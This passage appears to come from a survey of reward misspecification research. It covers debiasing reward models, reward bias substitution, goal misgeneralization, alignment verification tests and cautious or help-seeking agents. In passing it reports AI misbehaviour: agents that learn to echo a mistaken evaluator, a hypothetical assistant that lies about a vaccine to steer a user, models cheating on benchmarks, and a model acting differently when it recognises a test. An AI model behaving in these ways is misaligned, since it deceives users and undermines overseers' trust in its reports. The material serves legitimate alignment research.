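A repaired reward model may do well on a test only because the test resembles its training data. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, addressed this by changing how reliable a misleading cue was. In their training data, users asked a question and suggested an answer. The phrase "Yes, you are right." began 80% of preferred replies when the suggestion was right and 20% of rejected replies when it was wrong, so it usually accompanied the better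 reply.

In the test data, the researchers lowered the 80% in steps to 10% and raised the 20% to match. By the end, the phrase appeared mostly in the worse replies. Their own method separates the features of a reply that vary with the named bias from those that do not, and trains the reward model only on the second group.

They ran a similar test on shoe reviews. In training, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The test data broke this link to varying degrees, and the table gives each reward model's lowest accuracy across those degrees.

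| Reward model | "Yes, you are right." | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier repair method | 54% | 34% |
| Method of Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The ordinary model did worse than random scoring because it kept following the cue after the cue had stopped being useful. The repair prevented most of this, though 60% accuracy is not high with only two options. In the flattery test, the repaired model stayed within 0.05 of one trained without the added phrase. Much of the remaining error therefore probably arises because the task is difficult for a small model.

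The researchers also prove that their method can separate the two kinds of features under certain assumptions. One is that the features it keeps are statistically independent of the named bias. This is a strong assumption when the bias is length, because thorough answers tend to be longer. A reward model that keeps only features independent of length may lose part of its ability to reward thoroughness.

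Ng and colleagues give a second proof for biases that nobody has named. It assumes that there are several human judges, that they all care about every genuine merit, and that no false cue influences all of them. They acknowledge that a false cue used by every judge would look exactly like a genuine merit.

### A length penalty that moved the problem

These experiments mostly score a repaired reward model on existing answers. Training a language model with that reward model produces new answers, and the robot-arm experiments by Tien and colleagues showed how badly a policy can perform even when its reward does well on existing examples.

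Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can make a policy exploit another. They distinguish the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which evaluators check a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, which is the answers a language model gives after training on that reward. A repair can remove a bias from the audit distribution and create a new problem in the policy-induced distribution.

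They demonstrated this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on the scores of one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}(y)}{100}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which the researchers set to 0, 4 or 8. At the strongest setting, the model lost 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). They trained the model four times at each setting.

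As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

On TriviaQA, however, where the model has to write the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on average but became less informative. The chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change.

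One plausible explanation is that a length penalty gives a model a second incentive to omit expressions of doubt, since they take up tokens and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. The rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, though, so shortening the answers may also have harmed accuracy more directly.

The researchers use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a repair reduces one bias but the policy shifts towards another unwanted feature and the intended reward does not improve. They distinguish this from overcorrection, in which the intended reward falls without that shift. A repair may also bring a net improvement despite a shift, which they call contaminated success.

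### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the audit distribution can reliably predict these outcomes before training, even if the evaluator knows the intended reward of every answer in that distribution.

The reason lies in how developers train language models. They usually start from an existing model, the reference model, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. With β as the weight of this penalty, the best policy for a reward R is

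$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, but in proportion to how often the reference model already gave them. The result therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model. Scores on a fixed set of answers measure only the reward.

The proof uses a simplified case with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The intended reward is quality alone. The proxy reward adds up all three, and the repair deletes length from the sum. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's answers, and that ρ is the correlation between length and another feature. The repair then changes the averages in the trained policy's answers by

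$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

The table works this out for four invented reference models, with β = 1.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
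| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the repair and the audit distribution are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. Average length also falls by 1 in every row, so checking that the answers got shorter does not distinguish the rows either. The rows differ in which answers the reference model tends to make long. Rewarding length less produces more confident answers if the long answers are the hesitant ones, and worse answers if they are the good ones.

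The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also depends on the audit distribution being unrelated to the reference model. In this simplified case, an evaluator who audited the reference model's own answers and knew the quality of each one could measure the correlations and predict the outcome. Standard tests of reward models instead use a fixed collection of answers from other sources.

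Scores based on rankings also cannot detect changes in the size of the rewards, which a repair usually alters somewhat. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, and in the setting EPIC considers it would not change the best policy either. But when training penalises departures from a reference model, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the policy moves further from the reference model.

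### Published repairs under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a repair from Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On one set of prompts, the repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That correlation pools answers to different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high rewards, but a policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it gets.

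After the repair, all four recent reward models favoured shorter answers over longer ones to the same prompt. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. In best-of-N selection, the repair improved some results and worsened others. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics questions dropped by 3.6 points.

The researchers then examined 30 published works on repairing reward biases and found that none gave enough evidence to show that a repair had succeeded. In five, the intended reward, or the measure used in its place, fell in at least one setting. Two of these five are included because of falls found in the new tests. One of the two, the linear repair by Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five reward models tested. Another 12 works measured an improvement in the optimised policy but did not check whether other biases had grown. The remaining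 13 did not measure whether optimised policies had improved. None of the 30 measured confidence in an optimised policy's answers, although optimisation is likely to increase it when a repair penalises length.

Many of the 30 repairs may work, and a repair that improves answers overall can be worth having even if it makes them slightly too confident. But a developer choosing among the repairs cannot tell from the published results which other biases each one would introduce.

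### Checking a repair on trained policies

The remedy that Lamparth and colleagues propose is to test the repair on the answers it leads to:

1. Optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one, starting from the same reference model. A short training run or best-of-N selection is enough.
2. Compare the two policies on something close to the intended reward, such as the accuracy of their answers.
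3. Compare their length, confidence and sycophancy at least, whichever of these the repair was meant to change.
4. Repeat the comparison with a second reference model from a different family.
5. Report how much the repair changed the overall size of the rewards.

An evaluator with exact measurements of the intended reward and all the unwanted features can provably always tell the outcomes apart. This is unsurprising, because those measurements define the outcomes, but the result is useful in practice for knowing what to measure. Accuracy is a reasonable proxy for the intended reward on TriviaQA, but there is no similarly simple proxy for advice about a divorce.

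Two reference models are also a small sample when the outcome can depend heavily on the reference model. A developer who knows which model she will train should make it one of the two. Averages can mislead her as well. If half the answers become too confident and the other half too hesitant, average confidence may not change.

The most serious gap is that someone must still identify the biases to track. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a perfect result would establish only "no substitution within the measured panel". Repairing many biases at once does not solve this problem, because the policy can still shift towards a feature outside the panel.

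Correlations between features can suggest which behaviours to add to an evaluator's list. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage flattery. In their training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly. Such correlations are therefore more useful for choosing features to watch than for predicting what will happen. The evaluator could also give RewardExplainer pairs of answers from the policies before and after the repair and add the behaviours it finds to her list, but she still could not know when the list was complete.

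### Keeping a test back

A test that has guided a repair no longer presents unfamiliar conditions. The patched robot passes when started in cell 9 because its designer wrote the patch with cell 9 in mind. The same applies when a designer revises her reward repeatedly, as in He and Dragan's method, because each new version is based partly on the environments she has already corrected the reward for. To check the result, she needs a test that played no part in the repair, such as starting the corridor robot in cell 10.

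Fein and colleagues held back data in this way. For the best-of-N test, they computed the direction for length from 293 prompts and tested the repair on 512 others. This guards against a repair that fits only the prompts used to make it, but it is less informative about other kinds of prompts because both sets came from the same pool. In a harder check, they applied a direction computed from mathematics answers to the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. In the older reward model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the repair carried over to unfamiliar material.

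The flattery test by Ng and colleagues differed from training in the strength of the coincidence but used the same phrase. A reward model could learn to ignore "Yes, you are right." and still favour replies that open with "What a perceptive question!" Testing with other flattering phrases would show whether the repair worked on flattery in general or only on that phrase.

Held-back tests also become less reliable as a developer tries more repairs on them. If each useless repair has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer can reduce this risk by using one set of tests to choose a repair and another to test only that repair.

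The evidence on substitution suggests that the final test should also cover a bias the repair did not target. After repairing a preference for length, for example, a developer could use questions she has not used before to test a trained policy for overconfidence. If the policy fails and she uses those questions to improve the repair, she will need new ones to test the improved repair.

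## What a passed test proves when the relevant change is unknown

Suppose the repaired system also passes the new questions. The developer has no suspicions left to test, but users may still create a condition she hasn't thought of. How much the result should reassure her depends on whether her tests could have included that condition.

### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p she cannot reject solves

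$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

This assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices every failure. Suppose her 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the system treats all rewordings of a scenario alike. She has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. If her grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

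The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions she tested. Let c(x) be the probability that the system fails in condition x, and suppose no condition is more than k times as common in use as in the tests. Then

$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;k\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{3k}{n}$$

If the failing conditions are 50 times as common in deployment as in testing, 3,000 clean tests bound the deployment failure rate at 5% instead of 0.1%. The developer would need 150,000 clean tests to restore the 0.1% bound. If her tests never included the failing conditions, no multiplier is large enough to account for the change, and the clean tests give no bound at all.

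Replaying recent conversations keeps k close to 1 for most of what users do, but it gives no bound for conditions that arise only with a new feature.

### A glass tile in the corridor

Even testing every possible start may not be enough. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot writes a reward of 1 point for the parcel and nothing else. She would also want to deduct 5 points if the robot broke a glass floor tile by stepping on it, but the corridor has none, so she never thinks of this. Her written reward and her intended reward then give the same score for every move from all eleven starts. The robot fetches the parcel from every start, so its failure rate in this corridor is zero.

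A customer's corridor has a glass tile in cell 4. Starting from cell 0, the robot crosses the tile to fetch the parcel. This earns 1 point under the written reward and −4 under the intended one. Standing still would have earned 0, so the regret is 4. Examining the reward function would have revealed the fault only if somebody had thought of glass. If the function's only inputs are the positions of the robot and the parcel, a tester could not include a glass tile in the input.

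*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this limit in general. Several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, and even unlimited data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The reward is then only "partially identifiable" from the data. The paper works out which differences between reward functions remain hidden for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences of behaviour.

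They also ask whether the hidden differences matter for the reward's intended use, such as training a policy. Some differences, such as the overall scale of the rewards, often don't matter. The deduction for glass has no effect in the original corridor, but it matters if a customer's floor contains glass. Whether the developer has learned enough about the reward from a test therefore depends on where she plans to use the robot.

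Even without new objects, the same behaviour can be consistent with many different rewards. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so no behaviour can rule it out.

### Two goals that training cannot separate

A similar ambiguity affects what an agent learns. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it goal-environment ambiguity. They represent the environment as a diagram of variables and the causal links between them, and a distribution shift σ as a change in how some of the variables behave. Training covers a set of such distributions, S. The training environment is ambiguous between two objectives U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies throughout training:

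$$\Pi^{*}_{U}(\sigma)=\Pi^{*}_{\tilde U}(\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in S$$

Suppose a developer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. If the engineer is right about all the code in training, a model that reports whether the code works and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will both score perfectly. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. More tests on code that the engineer can judge correctly would not distinguish them, because both would pass.

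Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the wrong model in such cases. They assume that the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and that pursuing the alternative objective leads to very poor results somewhere outside training. The conclusion follows almost directly, because such a method may return either of two agents that both perform optimally in training.

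The paper reaches a stronger conclusion for an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every sufficiently capable agent will give the answers the evaluator believes, even when those answers are wrong. This is reward misspecification, because the feedback rewards agreeing with a mistaken evaluator.

Both results concern "robustly capable" agents, which act optimally under every distribution in question, something real systems rarely do. The researchers also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The stronger result requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward, so it doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings.

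Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others. In the maze with cheese on a dish, for example, agents were more likely to pursue the dish when their view encoded it six times. But a developer can't count on these tendencies to favour the goal she wants. The impossibility result would not cover a training method that used information from inside the model, if that information distinguished the honest model from the one that copies the engineer. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in this direction but don't offer such a method.

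Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that succeed in training and fail outside it. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, a mixture of two behaviours: answering questions labelled A and refusing those labelled B, and the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The original model had answered 65% correctly, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

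In another experiment, the labels were years. The mixture contained behaviours that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The researchers trained the model on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026. Each round improved accuracy on that year's questions, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who tested each new version on the current year's questions would have seen an improvement every time without learning how the model would handle the next year's.

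The researchers planted these behaviours, and none in the mixture answered questions labelled 2027, so training had no suitable behaviour to favour. They present the results as an existence proof and do not expect natural failures to look much like this. The reward was also correct throughout, so the fault lay in what the model had learned. Still, the experiment shows that scores can rise under the tested conditions while falling elsewhere, even when the task is the same.

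### Two tests that cover infinitely many environments

Brown and colleagues prove a much more hopeful result. Under certain assumptions, a tester who observes an agent in two specially built environments can verify it in infinitely many others. Those environments can differ in layout, available actions and how they respond to the agent, but they must share the same states and the same intended reward for each state.

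The method measures how much the agent values each state by offering it a gamble. The tester first rescales her intended reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, an agent in state s can either stay there forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. An agent that values s at 0.8 will stay if α is below 0.8 and gamble if α is above it.

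The tester sets α slightly below her own value for s in one environment and slightly above it in the other:

$$\alpha_{\text{low}}(s)=R(s)-\delta,\qquad \alpha_{\text{high}}(s)=R(s)+\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2}$$

Here γ is again the discount, and α ranges from 0 to 1. An agent passes if it stays in every state when α is low and gambles in every state when α is high. If it passes, its rescaled reward must be within δ of the tester's in every state.

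That limits the loss in other environments. An error of at most δ per step adds up, with discounting, to at most δ/(1 − γ), which is ε/2. The agent may overrate its own plan and underrate the best one, each by up to that much, so it loses at most ε by following its own. If the discount varies between environments, the tester should choose δ for the largest γ she expects.

In the glass tile example, suppose there are three states, with "parcel delivered" worth 1, "standing idle" worth 0.8 and "tile broken" worth 0, and let δ be 0.05. With α at 0.75, the designer would rather have the robot stand idle than take a 25% risk of breaking the tile. A robot that is indifferent to broken tiles values standing idle no more than breaking one, so it gambles and fails the test. If γ is 0.9, a robot that passes loses at most 1 of a possible 10 points in any environment with these states.

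These two environments expose a fault that testing from all eleven starts in the corridor missed. The tester has to include "tile broken" in her list of states, but she never has to imagine a tile in cell 4. The theorem does not cover hazards in a customer's building that are missing from her list.

The number of tests also somewhat understates the checking required, because each test reveals the agent's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the tester has to check 998 choices in each environment, or 1,996 across both.

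For a single environment, Brown and colleagues describe much shorter tests. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the tester and the robot use the same features. Every correct preference then limits the weights w′ that the robot can have. If a is a good action in state s and b a worse one, the weights must satisfy

$$w'^{\top}\big(\Phi(s,a)-\Phi(s,b)\big)>0$$

where Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot can expect, with discounting, after taking action a. Many of these conditions duplicate one another, and the tester can drop the duplicates. On a small grid representing an island, only two questions remained. One checks that the robot would rather finish at the goal than cross more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than enter the water.

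In a driving simulation, a program simulated the person whose values the test was meant to capture. The best tests correctly classified every candidate reward as acceptable or unacceptable, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study, a test based on real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

### Where the assumptions fail for neural networks

The two-environment test requires the tester to know the intended reward of every state. A developer worried about a misspecified reward usually lacks this information. For a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so she could not list every state, let alone assign each one a reward.

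She also needs to know what the agent would do in every state. With an open neural network, she can calculate the probability of each action in any state she gives it, but she cannot test every state. If she can only watch the agent act, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because an agent that sometimes acts at random may happen to choose well every time she observes it. An agent that takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there.

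The assumption of rationality is probably the hardest to defend. The theorem requires an agent that always takes the best action for some fixed reward, even in a test environment unlike any it has seen. The Amidar agent mostly stood still after a small change to its starting board, which does not suggest that standing still was its goal. If a network responds to an unfamiliar gamble out of habit, its answer doesn't show what it will do in a customer's building. A language model that recognises the gamble as a test might also choose differently in use. Brown and colleagues leave relaxing the rationality assumption to future work.

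They consider the shared, linear features in their shorter tests their biggest assumption. Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because a neural network can learn complicated features and combine them in a final weighted sum. They also point to methods that let a robot detect when its features cannot explain a person's instructions and ask for a new feature. This could help if someone's instructions concerned the glass tile, but not if nobody mentioned it.

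The theorem is therefore compatible with the ambiguity described by Skalse and colleagues. Two tests can cover infinitely many environments only because the tester has already listed everything that may matter and assumed that the agent's choices reflect stable values.

### A change in the agent

The agent can change even when conditions stay the same, because developers often test one version of a system and then train it for longer or replace it with a larger one. Pan and colleagues kept each faulty reward fixed and varied the size of the network that learned from it, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task. With four of their nine faulty rewards, the intended reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size.

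One of the four was the highway reward that led larger networks to block the ramp. The researchers excluded ambiguous policies trained on this reward, then labelled 7 of the remaining 23 problematic and the rest acceptable. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of the sudden change in behaviour at larger sizes.

Changes other than size also mattered. In a flying game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and intended rewards, but later lowered the intended reward while the proxy kept rising. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the intended reward and left the proxy about the same. A passed test therefore applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, with the controls it had during the test.

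Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the intended reward. They took a small network that people had judged acceptable and measured how differently each new policy acted in the same situations. On the highway policies, three versions of this measure gave a problematic policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With another faulty reward on the same road, the best of the three was right only 57% of the time. A new policy can also act very differently because it is better.

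Later evidence is mixed on whether stronger language models cheat more, as *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* report different results. The models compared also differ in their training, so the results cannot show whether a single faulty reward becomes harmful at some threshold of capability. To find out, a developer would have to repeat her tests on her own model at several sizes and training stages.

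### Caution about anything unfamiliar

A developer who can't say in advance what will change may still be able to influence how the system responds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a robot that, like He and Dragan's program, treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot uses the remaining uncertainty to choose its actions, rather than to choose questions as He and Dragan's program does.

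In their lava example, the training map contains dirt, grass and a target. The robot works out how plausible each possible set of intended weights w is, given the written weights w̃ and the training map M:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The vector φ̃ records how much dirt, grass and so on the robot encounters when it follows the written reward on the training map. The number β, like κ earlier, measures how careful the designer is. Z(w) corrects for weights that give every behaviour a high score.

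No behaviour on the training map encounters lava, so the weight for lava affects neither φ̃'s score nor Z(w). The robot's belief about lava therefore stays as uncertain as it was at the start, even if the designer wrote a weight of zero for lava. The robot becomes more certain about dirt and grass, because changing their weights would have changed its behaviour.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over all plausible weights would not make it cautious, because that amounts to using the average weights. Instead, the researchers draw a sample of plausible weights and have the robot assume the worst of them at every step. It chooses the route ξ that maximises

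$$\sum_t \min_i\; w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

Suppose the corridor robot considers weights of −5, 0 and +5 equally plausible for a glass tile. If it uses the average, 0, it crosses the tile to get the parcel. If it cautiously assumes −5, it expects a total of −4 from crossing and stays where it is.

Planning for the worst case also requires a point of comparison, because changing what counts as zero reward can change the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the average conditions on the training map worked best. They suspect this was because their test maps closely resembled the training maps.

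Lava made up about 5% of the test maps, and the researchers counted how often the robot entered it. In the simplest version, the cautious robot had a separate indicator for each kind of ground, including lava, and it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had no lava indicator and saw only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. It still avoided lava far better than a robot that took the written reward literally, provided the designer had based her reward directly on those measurements.

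Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target, so the reward function might receive no sign that the lava was unfamiliar. The corridor robot would have the same problem if its inputs were only its own position and the parcel's, because it could not detect the glass and would have no reason to be cautious.

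The same approach can handle a misleading coincidence. In another experiment, two sensors always agreed about the ground in training, but on the test map some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The written reward relied on one sensor. Because the designer could equally well have meant the other, the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It could usually go around the lava on their maps, but in a corridor it may have to give up on the task. Suppose the floor tile is harmless in 99 of 100 customers' buildings. A robot that crossed it in every building would earn 99 points and lose 4, while the cautious robot would earn nothing. The cautious robot's behaviour makes sense only if the possible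 damage is much greater than the value of the deliveries, and planning for the worst case does not compare the two.

The method also depends on the designer's mistakes fitting its simple model of how designers make errors. Like He and Dragan's method, it needs suitable features, and the amounts of red, green and blue would probably not be enough to describe the ground.

### Asking for help

A robot that asks before crossing can avoid the damage without giving up every delivery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be an important use of the robot's uncertainty. A system can ask for help both during development and after release.

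*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. It compared several methods for deciding when an agent should ask. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes.

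Further investigation suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This makes sense because running to the right always led to the coin in training. The agent may therefore detect nothing unfamiliar in a level where the coin has moved. A late request does little harm in a video game, but the corridor robot would have broken the tile before it asked.

A language model may be even less likely to ask for guidance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an assistant that schedules meetings and has wrongly learned to prefer restaurants. The assistant lies about how well a vaccine works so that the user will agree to meet at a restaurant, and the user falls ill. A request to arrange a meeting may look the same whether or not a disease is spreading, so a check for unfamiliar requests might never prompt the assistant to ask.

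One possible remedy is a separate detector that examines the raw inputs instead of the agent's internal state. It might flag a coin in an unusual place, but it might also flag every harmless change in the scenery. Suppose a dangerous change occurs in one situation in 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of ordinary situations. Only about 4% of its requests for help would then concern a dangerous change. A more sensitive detector would catch more dangerous changes, but the supervisor would have to check more false alarms and might start approving requests without looking closely.
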